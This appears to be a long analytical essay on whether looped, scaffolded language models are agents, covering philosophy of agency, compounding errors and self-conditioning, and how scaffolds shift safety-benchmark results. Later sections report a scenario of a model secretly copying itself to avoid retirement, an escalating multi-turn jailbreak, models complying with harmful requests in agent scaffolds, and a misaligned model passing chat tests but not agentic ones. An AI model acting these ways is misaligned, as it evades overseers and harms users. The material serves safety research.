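*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the requirement that an agent act for reasons to Elizabeth Anscombe. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that the agent's reasons for acting would answer. For Donald Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude with a belief, and it must both make sense of the action and cause it.

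A looped model can easily give an answer to "Why?". Suppose the user wants the diagram wherever newcomers will see it, and the model writes that newcomers read the README first, then edits the README. Davidson's condition requires that this reason caused the edit. A tester could change the sentence in the history to say that newcomers read the setup guide first, then rerun the next call. If the model still puts the diagram in the README, the stated reason probably didn't influence the edit.

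*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) describes a more demanding version, which Dung associates with Christine Korsgaard. On this version, an agent has to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. This is meant to explain what makes a reason the agent's own. For example, a person's brain computes how to move an arm, but the person can't reflect on those computations, and they are not the person's reasons for reaching out. Dung proposes that beliefs and this kind of reflection are together sufficient for intentional agency, but leaves open whether they are necessary. He thinks the systems Butlin credits with acting for reasons, which search ahead using a model of their environment, have shown only an advanced form of goal-directedness.

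A scaffold can add a call that criticises each plan before another call carries it out. This counts as an agent reflecting on its reasons only if the calls belong to one subject, so a critic who denies that any subject persists from one call to the next will not accept it as reflection.

Being answerable for an action also requires more than being able to answer questions about it. Fourie distinguishes moral agency, which depends on inner motivation, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A corporation has legal agency because it can make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but allows that one could become a legal agent.

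Philosophers have had a similar argument about corporations. Peter French held that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of its members into a decision of the company, much as a scaffold turns model calls into a run. Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members, which is close to the claim that a loop only repeats the model's choices. Courts can fine a company without settling this question, because it owns property and lasts long enough to pay. A looped model owns no property, and its operator can delete its history at any time, so for now someone else has to be held responsible for what it does.

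### Agency in several dimensions

Dung scores a system on five dimensions of agency rather than treating any of these requirements as a single threshold. A loop affects some of the dimensions much more than others.

| Dimension | What Dung looks for | What a plain loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | behaviour that a goal helps to predict | results to respond to |
| Autonomy | starting to act without outside intervention, and learning | many actions per request, though someone still makes the request |
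| Efficacy | affecting the world without a go-between | a great deal, through tools |
| Planning | choices that depend on one another, and learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later | time for a plan to unfold |
| Intentionality | beliefs, and reflection on one's reasons | a place to record reasons |

According to Dung, language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy, so the loop contributes most to these two. He treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for the other dimensions of agency. A robot that moves at random may move and knock things over without help, but it is not an agent because it has no goal.

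On this account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. A looped model therefore has more agency than the same model answering single prompts, as long as the loop does not lower any of the scores. It might lower one if the system drifts from its goal over a long run.

Other graded accounts divide agency differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes a scale of goal complexity, which depends on the number of steps a goal takes, the criteria it combines and the constraints it imposes. A loop lets a model pursue goals that take more steps, but it doesn't make the model better at balancing criteria. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking about agency in dimensions rather than looking for a canonical definition.

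An enactivist could object that such profiles measure how closely a system resembles an agent but leave out what makes goals matter to the system. Dung anticipates this objection and replies that an account which rules out artificial agency from the start can't describe how AI systems differ from one another. Such an account would also imply that an AI system functionally identical to a human being was not an agent, which he finds implausible.

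### Which disagreements are about words

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a tension between the computing and philosophical uses of "agent", since AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Much of the dispute is about how to use the word. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent by its use of feedback. They could watch the same run as Barandiaran and Almendros, agree with them about what the system will do next, and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

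Some disagreements are about more than words even though they make no difference to behaviour. If things can go well or badly for a looped model, people may owe it something. Whether it should have legal standing is a practical decision about who pays for damage, and defining "agent" better won't settle it.

Other parts of the dispute do yield predictions. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT never "realizes" its mistakes unless someone prompts it, and that it often repeats itself unproductively as a result. A coding agent that runs tests and fixes its own edit when one fails is a counterexample if "someone" means the user. They could reply that the failed test is itself a prompt, but that reply would also count against bacteria, which need signals from the water.

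If a language model running in a loop has no lasting subject, we should expect a gap between the rules the system can recite and the rules it follows. The gap should grow when the scaffold summarizes the history or starts new sessions, and shrink when the rules stay in the input. If the gap doesn't change under these conditions, its cause is probably in the model rather than in how the scaffold joins the calls together.

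To test for goals, Dung points to outcome devaluation, a method from animal psychology. Experimenters make an outcome less valuable to an animal and see whether it stops doing the action that used to produce it. An animal acting from habit carries on for a while. Similarly, one could tell a looped model halfway through a run that the user no longer wants the diagram, without telling it to stop. A system that chooses actions for their outcomes should drop the remaining steps, even those it has carried out in every earlier run, while one that continues a familiar transcript may still draw the diagram.

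## Do errors over a long run follow from single-step accuracy?

If the deflationary view is right, a model's accuracy on single steps should predict how often it completes a long run. But some runs go worse than single-step accuracy implies because the model reads its own earlier mistakes, and others go much better because something catches the mistakes.

### The constant-accuracy calculation

Suppose that a model takes each step correctly with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the run. A run of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^t$, which falls to one half when

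$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}.$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. For $p = 0.99$ the answer is about 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ it is about 693. On a test of 100 separate steps, the first model would make about one mistake and the second would usually make none. A tester could easily fail to tell them apart, although the second lasts about ten times as long.

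In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this formula to argue that slow gains on short tests can hide fast gains in the length of task a model can finish. They note that Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether $p$ is still rising. But it assumes that $p$ stays constant during the run and that nothing repairs a mistake, and a loop can break both assumptions.

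### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple, repetitive task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and outputs the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The prompt supplies the plan and all the knowledge needed, so any mistake is in carrying out the plan.

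The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, which were told to answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean about 95.5% or less per turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would complete 69 turns without a mistake in about half of its runs.

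Part of this gap may arise because the first turn is a poor test. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. Testing the operations separately would not have been much better, because when the models had no total to carry from turn to turn, they were nearly perfect at both looking up numbers and adding two given numbers.

Accuracy on individual turns also kept falling as the run went on, which means the models were making new mistakes more often. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had given before, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

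### Errors planted in the history

As a run gets longer, the input grows and accumulates more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the effects of these two changes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

When all the answers planted in the model's history were correct, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, which the length of the input could explain. When more of the planted answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even though the history had the same number of turns. This further drop is self-conditioning, meaning a model becomes more likely to err because its history contains its own earlier errors.

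Larger models did better on long runs. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning uses the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, so a history of wrong answers leads it to give more wrong answers. If so, making a model larger would not solve the problem, because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in the prompt. The results are consistent with this hypothesis.

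Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, though. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes that could cause more. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards (both figures are invented). It would complete 100 turns without a mistake in 37% of runs, the same as if the rate stayed at 1%. But the average number of mistakes per run would rise from 1 to about 4.3. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after one mistake but not after several, which include a lot of programming.

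Evidence from more realistic tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read another group's annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions. Many of these agents repeated an action that had already failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this behaviour in agents built on small models and traces it to the text of the failed call itself. A warning that named the call and forbade it made a repeat slightly more likely. When the scaffold instead replaced the call with a description of what had gone wrong, which kept the information about the failure, the models stopped repeating the call exactly, at least when they always output the most likely token.

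### What reasoning models changed

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out their working at length before they answer. When the Qwen3 models ran in this mode, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training on results may make a model less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to get the task right, which would support the view that training on consequences makes a model an agent. Alternatively, the model may work out each turn afresh because the scaffold removes its earlier reasoning from the history. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it were still prone to self-conditioning, but their earlier reasoning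 stayed in the history, so this comparison does not show which explanation is right.

Changing the scaffold can also help, without any change to the model. Gemma3 12B continued for longer when it was shown only the most recent turns, which is possible here because it needs only the last total. Asking models to check their previous answers was less useful. The checks filled up the context, and the models made further mistakes while checking.

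In the same 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single output while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for later models, so these figures don't show what current ones can do. They are also weak evidence about a loop, because the models received nothing from outside while producing the output.

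### One mistake carried forward

A single uncorrected mistake can also make a run go wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, a ledger of 400 records and had it number each one, copy a code, add two integers and flag any code it had seen before. The model made no numbering mistakes in 20 runs (8,000 lines) or in another 20 on a second machine. Counting up by one is evidently much easier than keeping a running sum, so "accuracy per step" means little unless the step is defined.

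The counter also went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, although the model's handling of the individual records hardly changed. A test of whether the model can add one to a number would not have predicted these failures.

In another experiment, Serval edited one of the model's past lines, about 100 records into the run, so that its counter was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This differs from self-conditioning because every later line correctly adds one to the line before. When the scaffold stated the true count before each record, the counter was right again within two steps in every run. A single reminder, given after the first mistake in 15 runs of a version with the irrelevant text, was less reliable. The counter never recovered in five runs, and it recovered and stayed right to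 the end in only four.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long runs. Here too, the most common problem was a turn that was correct in itself but built on a wrong result from an earlier turn. Forgetting relevant information was less common.

Serval's ledger also shows how an error rate can appear to rise when the model is not getting worse at the same step. The rate of first mistakes in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half of the run to about 1.1% in the second. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier could only come up late in the run, and the model missed many of them. It did not get worse at spotting codes repeated after 5 or 40 records, but it did begin to flag new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had more old codes to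 confuse them with. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although that left only five late errors on each machine.

In all these experiments, a mistake can exist only in the history. A coding agent's bad edit is also in the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the two, and its title gives the main result. If the scaffold deletes the record of a bad edit but leaves the file alone, the model loses its best clue to why the tests are failing. Removing errors from the history therefore helps with a running sum but may hurt with a code base.

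### Failure per minute of human work

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps. The research organisation METR instead measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it, and reports the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of this human time, which gives the constant-accuracy formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent would then have a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

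If the failure rate is constant, as proposed, an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 50% figure was 59 minutes, so the 80% figure should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering when one fails.

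In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change. If $T$ is the length at which success is one half, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives Ord's constant rate. The rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. In early February, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical $k$ for AI agents at about 0.6. The table shows what these values imply.

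| Task length | Constant rate ($k = 1$) | AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | People ($k = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 × T | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Hamilton's result may be compatible with the experiments in which errors lead to more errors, because the formula describes success across many tasks. The failure rate within a task could be constant even if $k$ is below 1. Suppose that agents get through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.5, and that half the tasks of every length are easy (all figures invented). Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and about 43% on three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because easy tasks account for more of the successes as tasks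 get longer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's cannot show whether the failure rate changes within a task, and proposes running the same task repeatedly instead. In the invented example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are always equal if each task has a constant failure rate and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the rate falls within a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the matching task is less than twice as long.

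This test gave no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. It pointed to a rising rate for all five frontier models in METR's older data release and for nine out of ten in the newer one, but for none of those ten when Zhao separated tasks that people had actually timed from tasks with estimated times. The test also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent. Even a rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that the question needs experiments on the same task at several lengths. For now, Ord's constant rate is a reasonable rule of thumb around the 50% mark, and the evidence does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

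Some failures look more like a collapse than gradual decay. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop of unproductive behaviour, and these rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection with the context filling up. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would other causes.

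### When something catches the error

The constant-accuracy formula can also greatly underestimate how often long runs succeed. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, and tests catch nine out of ten errors in time for the model to fix them. The rate of uncorrected errors drops to 0.1%, and the length at which half the runs succeed rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as switching to a model with a tenth of the error rate.

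How much real feedback helps depends on what the model does with it. The earlier estimate of a 92% chance of repairing a bug in five attempts assumed that the attempts were independent. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds that small code models tend to write a near-copy of their failed program when they are shown it, and do better when they start again without seeing it. Asking the models to explain the failure first reduced the copying, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters matched its score with fresh attempts, but generated 2.5 times as much text.

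Reasoning models are often better at recovering from errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on some benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the models without that training recovered more often. Such recovery can happen within a single output, so not all error correction in a looped system comes from the loop.

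In other cases, errors over a long run clearly do follow from single-step accuracy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model would need to average about one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without an error. The system sampled several answers for each move and chose between them by vote. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, a majority vote among three answers would reduce the error rate to about 0.03%. The run length with an even chance of no errors would then rise from 69 steps to about 2,300. However, voting removes only the mistakes that most samples do not share, and it made little difference when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum.

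### Predicting a run from isolated prompts

Defenders of the deflationary view can accept most of these results if they give up the idea that one number describes a model's accuracy. Sinha and colleagues discovered self-conditioning by writing histories themselves and asking the model for the next answer, so a tester can measure it without running a loop. To predict a whole run, the tester would need to know the error rate on many kinds of history and roughly how often the run produces each kind. Those frequencies are hard to estimate because they depend on the tools, the tests and what the scaffold deletes, as well as on the model. A tester who uses only clean prompts will overestimate how accurate a system is over a long run if it copies its own mistakes, and underestimate it if the system repairs them.

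But a surprising error rate is not a sign of agency. A photocopier that copies its own copies produces a worse page each time, and one copy of a clean original doesn't show how quickly the pages will get worse. Correcting errors doesn't require a goal either. Computer memory corrects flipped bits automatically, and the million-step system corrected wrong moves by counting votes. A rising error rate is also different from goal drift, since a system can get every sum wrong while still doing nothing but adding. Repairing mistakes would be evidence of goal-directedness if the system repaired only those that stood in the way of the outcome, and did so for that reason.

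## Does the same model behave differently inside a scaffold?

A model's error rate can change when a developer puts it into a scaffold. The model may also agree with users more readily, carry out requests it would refuse in a chat, or win games it could not win before. If the loop only repeats the model's choices, these changes should be small, or at least predictable from the model's answers to single prompts. The best way to test this is to change only the software around the model.

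### The same questions, asked in four ways

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same safety questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social stereotypes, common misconceptions, refusing too many or too few requests, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After Gringras removed unusable records, 60,112 scored answers remained.

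The first scaffold is a ReAct loop, a common type. It lets the model use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question, for up to five turns. In the second, another call to the same model criticises the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the model may then revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, a separate call answers each one, and a final call combines the answers.

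| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct loop | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalence, and the first two scaffolds pass that test.

Most of the ReAct runs never looped, so the finding that the model's answers hardly changed is weaker support for the deflationary view than it seems. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and of the 14,441 ReAct runs with tool-call records, only 3,517 included one. The other three-quarters were single model calls with a longer prompt. The tools also brought in no outside information, because they could only calculate, take notes and search text that the model already had. And the benchmarks consist of single questions, so the model never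 had to deal with the consequences of an answer, as a coding agent has to deal with its own bad edit. We can therefore infer very little from this result about long tasks.

Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure is small mostly because each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so outcomes vary a lot within any group of answers. If three configurations score 75% for safety and a fourth scores 68%, the configuration explains only about 0.5% of the variance, but the fourth still produces one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

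### How map-reduce changes the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras examined 150 map-reduce runs in detail. In 75 of them, the text to be split up contained answer options, but only eight of the 423 sub-questions did. Almost all the sub-questions were therefore open-ended, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to match the answers to one of them.

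Suppose a model reads that a nurse and a mechanic are waiting for a bus and is asked which of them is bad at maths, with "the text doesn't say" as one option. A sub-question such as "What does the text suggest about who is bad at maths?" leaves out that option, which makes a guess based on a stereotype more likely. On questions the text doesn't settle, DeepSeek picked the stereotyped option 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time under map-reduce.

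To test the explanation, Gringras ran map-reduce again on 200 questions for each of five models, this time adding the options to every sub-question. In total, direct calls gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000, ordinary map-reduce gave 681, and map-reduce with the options gave 784. The new version recovered about 60% of the loss, ranging from 91% for Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4. Its prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery. A small test with DeepSeek also supports the explanation. On the same 50 questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while the version in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, lost only 4. LangChain's version includes the whole question in every call.

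Comparing question formats alone would not have predicted the size or direction of this effect. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five of the models the same questions with and without answer options, and they scored higher without them. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share without a stereotype from 94.3% to 99.2%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open answers while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones. The open answer was final in that experiment, but in map-reduce a later call had to turn it back into a choice between options that the earlier calls had not been given.

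The model seems to behave differently mainly because the scaffold gives it a different question. A person who hears only half of a question over the phone will also answer differently, without any change of character. This is consistent with the deflationary view, because a tester could put the sub-questions to the model one at a time and get the same answers. But the tester would first need to know the sub-questions, which the model writes during the run.

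### Averages that hide large shifts

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average. This table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because the provider served the wrong version for these questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
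| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

When asked directly, Opus 4.6 resisted more than four times as often as Llama 4. On the same questions in a map-reduce scaffold, Opus's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8, which left the two almost level.

One possible reason is that the models split up the questions differently. In these questions, the user gives some personal details, which may include political views, and asks for an opinion. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama's. Across all five models, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned them and 60.3% when they didn't. So map-reduce may often have hidden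 the user's views from the calls that answered Llama's sub-questions and passed them on to the calls that answered Opus's. But this is only a correlation. The final call always saw the user's full message, and the questions that led to such mentions may have been the ones most likely to produce sycophancy anyway.

The critic's average is misleading too. Half of the stereotype questions include the information needed to answer them, and half do not. With a critic, the models' accuracy rose slightly when the right answer was "unknown" (from 96.8% to 98.6%), but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the text gave the answer. Gains on other benchmarks, including 4.1 points on common misconceptions, offset most of this drop in the overall figure. A company that read only that figure would conclude that the critic makes no difference, and would not expect its system to refuse to give answers that are plainly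 in the text.

Gringras also tested the effect of extra calls separately from the effect of their instructions. In one experiment, the models answered stereotype questions either directly or through chains of four calls. When the extra calls had minimal instructions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points. When they had instructions to search aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The chains with minimal instructions are the paper's closest test of repetition itself. Their effect was larger for Llama on questions about common misconceptions, where its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 79.3%.

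Individual answers can change even when the average stays the same. Gringras compared 46,354 pairs of answers to the same question, one with a scaffold and one without, and 14.8% of the pairs differed in whether the answer counted as safe or correct. Some would have differed anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But a tester who knows only the averages could be badly wrong about how a long run will end, because each action affects the next.

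### When the user disagrees

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports that extra turns and chances to reconsider make models more sycophantic, with a headline rise of 12.8 points. This seems to contradict the finding that extra calls have little effect on sycophancy, but the paper's experimental conditions explain most of the conflict.

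Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Half of the reviews were fake. The models were older than Gringras's. The "scaffolding" consisted of further turns of conversation, with no tools. These are the averages over the six models.

| What happened after the first answer | Reviews judged genuine | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | |
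| The user asked "Are you sure?" | 62.8% | +3.0 points |
| The model listed reasons for and against | 65.8% | +6.1 points |
| The user said the answer was wrong | 70.9% | +11.2 points |

(The last change is the headline result, but the paper's own table gives 11.2 points and not 12.8.)

The large rise therefore occurred only when the user contradicted the model. In Gringras's experiment, nobody contradicted it. The question included the user's opinion from the start, and the critic had instructions to look for sycophancy. Both results could be right, because Gringras mostly added model calls, whereas in Jittham's main condition the user disagreed with the model.

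The share of reviews judged genuine is also an odd measure of sycophancy, because the user always argued against the model's first answer. GPT-4.1 first judged 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so in nearly all of its trials the user insisted that the review was fake. Its share of "genuine" verdicts still rose to 96.5%.

A better measure is how often a model changed its verdict. The rate was between 4% and 11% when the user asked "Are you sure?" and between 15.5% and 34% when the user said the answer was wrong. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to Jittham, 19.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong under contradiction and 6.1% went from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3 points. Contradiction plausibly makes models change their verdicts, but the paper doesn't reliably show how often.

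Giving way isn't always a fault. In Jittham's experiment, the user contradicted every answer, so the objection contained no information about the review, and a model judged only on accuracy should have ignored it. But in a coding agent's loop, "that didn't work" is often the most useful text in the history. A good agent has to change its approach when a test fails and keep its answer when a user is mistaken, even though both reach the model as text. None of these experiments measured how well models distinguish the two cases.

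This kind of sycophancy also doesn't depend on a working loop. A tester could give the model a review, a first verdict and an objection in a single prompt. Testers could use such prompts to predict how a model behaves under pressure, but only if they think to include the pressure.

### From what a model says to what an agent does

Many safety tests only describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which of several actions is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave.

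In the main example, the model answers a questionnaire about a scenario in which an AI company will retire it tomorrow and replace it with a version that has had more safety training. The model has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself, and it is asked whether it would. An agent really in this position would receive much messier information, such as messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about the company switching to a new version, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. It would have to notice by itself that there was a decision to make, and find the relevant facts and the one dangerous option that the questionnaire supplies.

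Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss four differences, the first of which is a difference in input. They cite evidence that models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. If a model gives conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be wrong about what the model would do. They also mention jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A model may say it would refuse a jailbreak and then comply when it receives one.

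The outputs also differ. A questionnaire typically offers a few ready-made options, while an agent builds a course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless. Tools also extend what a model can do. In one cited experiment, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them.

Their third difference is interaction. A model usually answers a questionnaire item once, but an agent acts, sees what happened and acts again, so a plan may become visibly harmful only after many steps. Long exchanges can also make a model less likely to refuse. One jailbreak starts with innocent requests and gradually escalates by referring back to the model's own replies. It succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of attempts. Self-conditioning is another effect that a single answer can't reveal.

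Finally, the scaffold affects how the model works through a problem, by prompting it to plan, keep notes or compare alternatives. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate in the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. With another, o1-preview's solutions to machine-learning competitions beat the median human 59.1% of the time, up from 13.6%.

Much of this evidence is indirect. Results on puzzles and competitions measure ability, and a model that solves more puzzles in a scaffold may still make the same choice in a moral dilemma. Sensitivity to wording is a problem for questionnaires even when no agent is involved. The paper also suggests that people would have little reason to develop scaffolds if they could infer the effects from a bare model's responses. This argument is weak because a bare model can't run commands, so a scaffold would be useful even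 if everyone knew in advance which command the model would choose.

The strongest evidence comes from direct comparisons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out inside an agent scaffold, without any jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found something similar for web-browsing agents. These results are hard to reconcile with the role-play version of the deflationary view. If the loop merely lets an existing character act, a character that refuses in a chat should also refuse when it has tools. A defender could reply that a transcript full of tool calls brings out a different character, but would then have to predict when this happens.

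The training view has a more natural explanation. Developers have mostly taught models to refuse by comparing pairs of short replies to short prompts, so models may not refuse as reliably when inputs look very different. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make this argument and cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard training of this kind to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. If so, the scaffold exposes a gap in the training, and training on agent runs should narrow it, though perhaps only for similar scaffolds. That is a serious limitation, because outside developers can put a model into any scaffold they like.

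Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Their argument is against questionnaires, which are only one way to test a model with single prompts. A tester could instead give the model the cluttered history of a real agent and see which tool call it makes. This would still be a single model call, but with realistic inputs and no ready-made options, so most of their objections about inputs and outputs would no longer apply. Their objection about interaction would remain, because the tester would see only one step of the run, and later steps depend on that step.

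### One model, two scores

The largest difference between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of ability made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two scaffolds. Each row below is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

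| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 80 when both use low effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

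The scaffolds differ in what they carry from one request to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, and it condenses the history when it gets long. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

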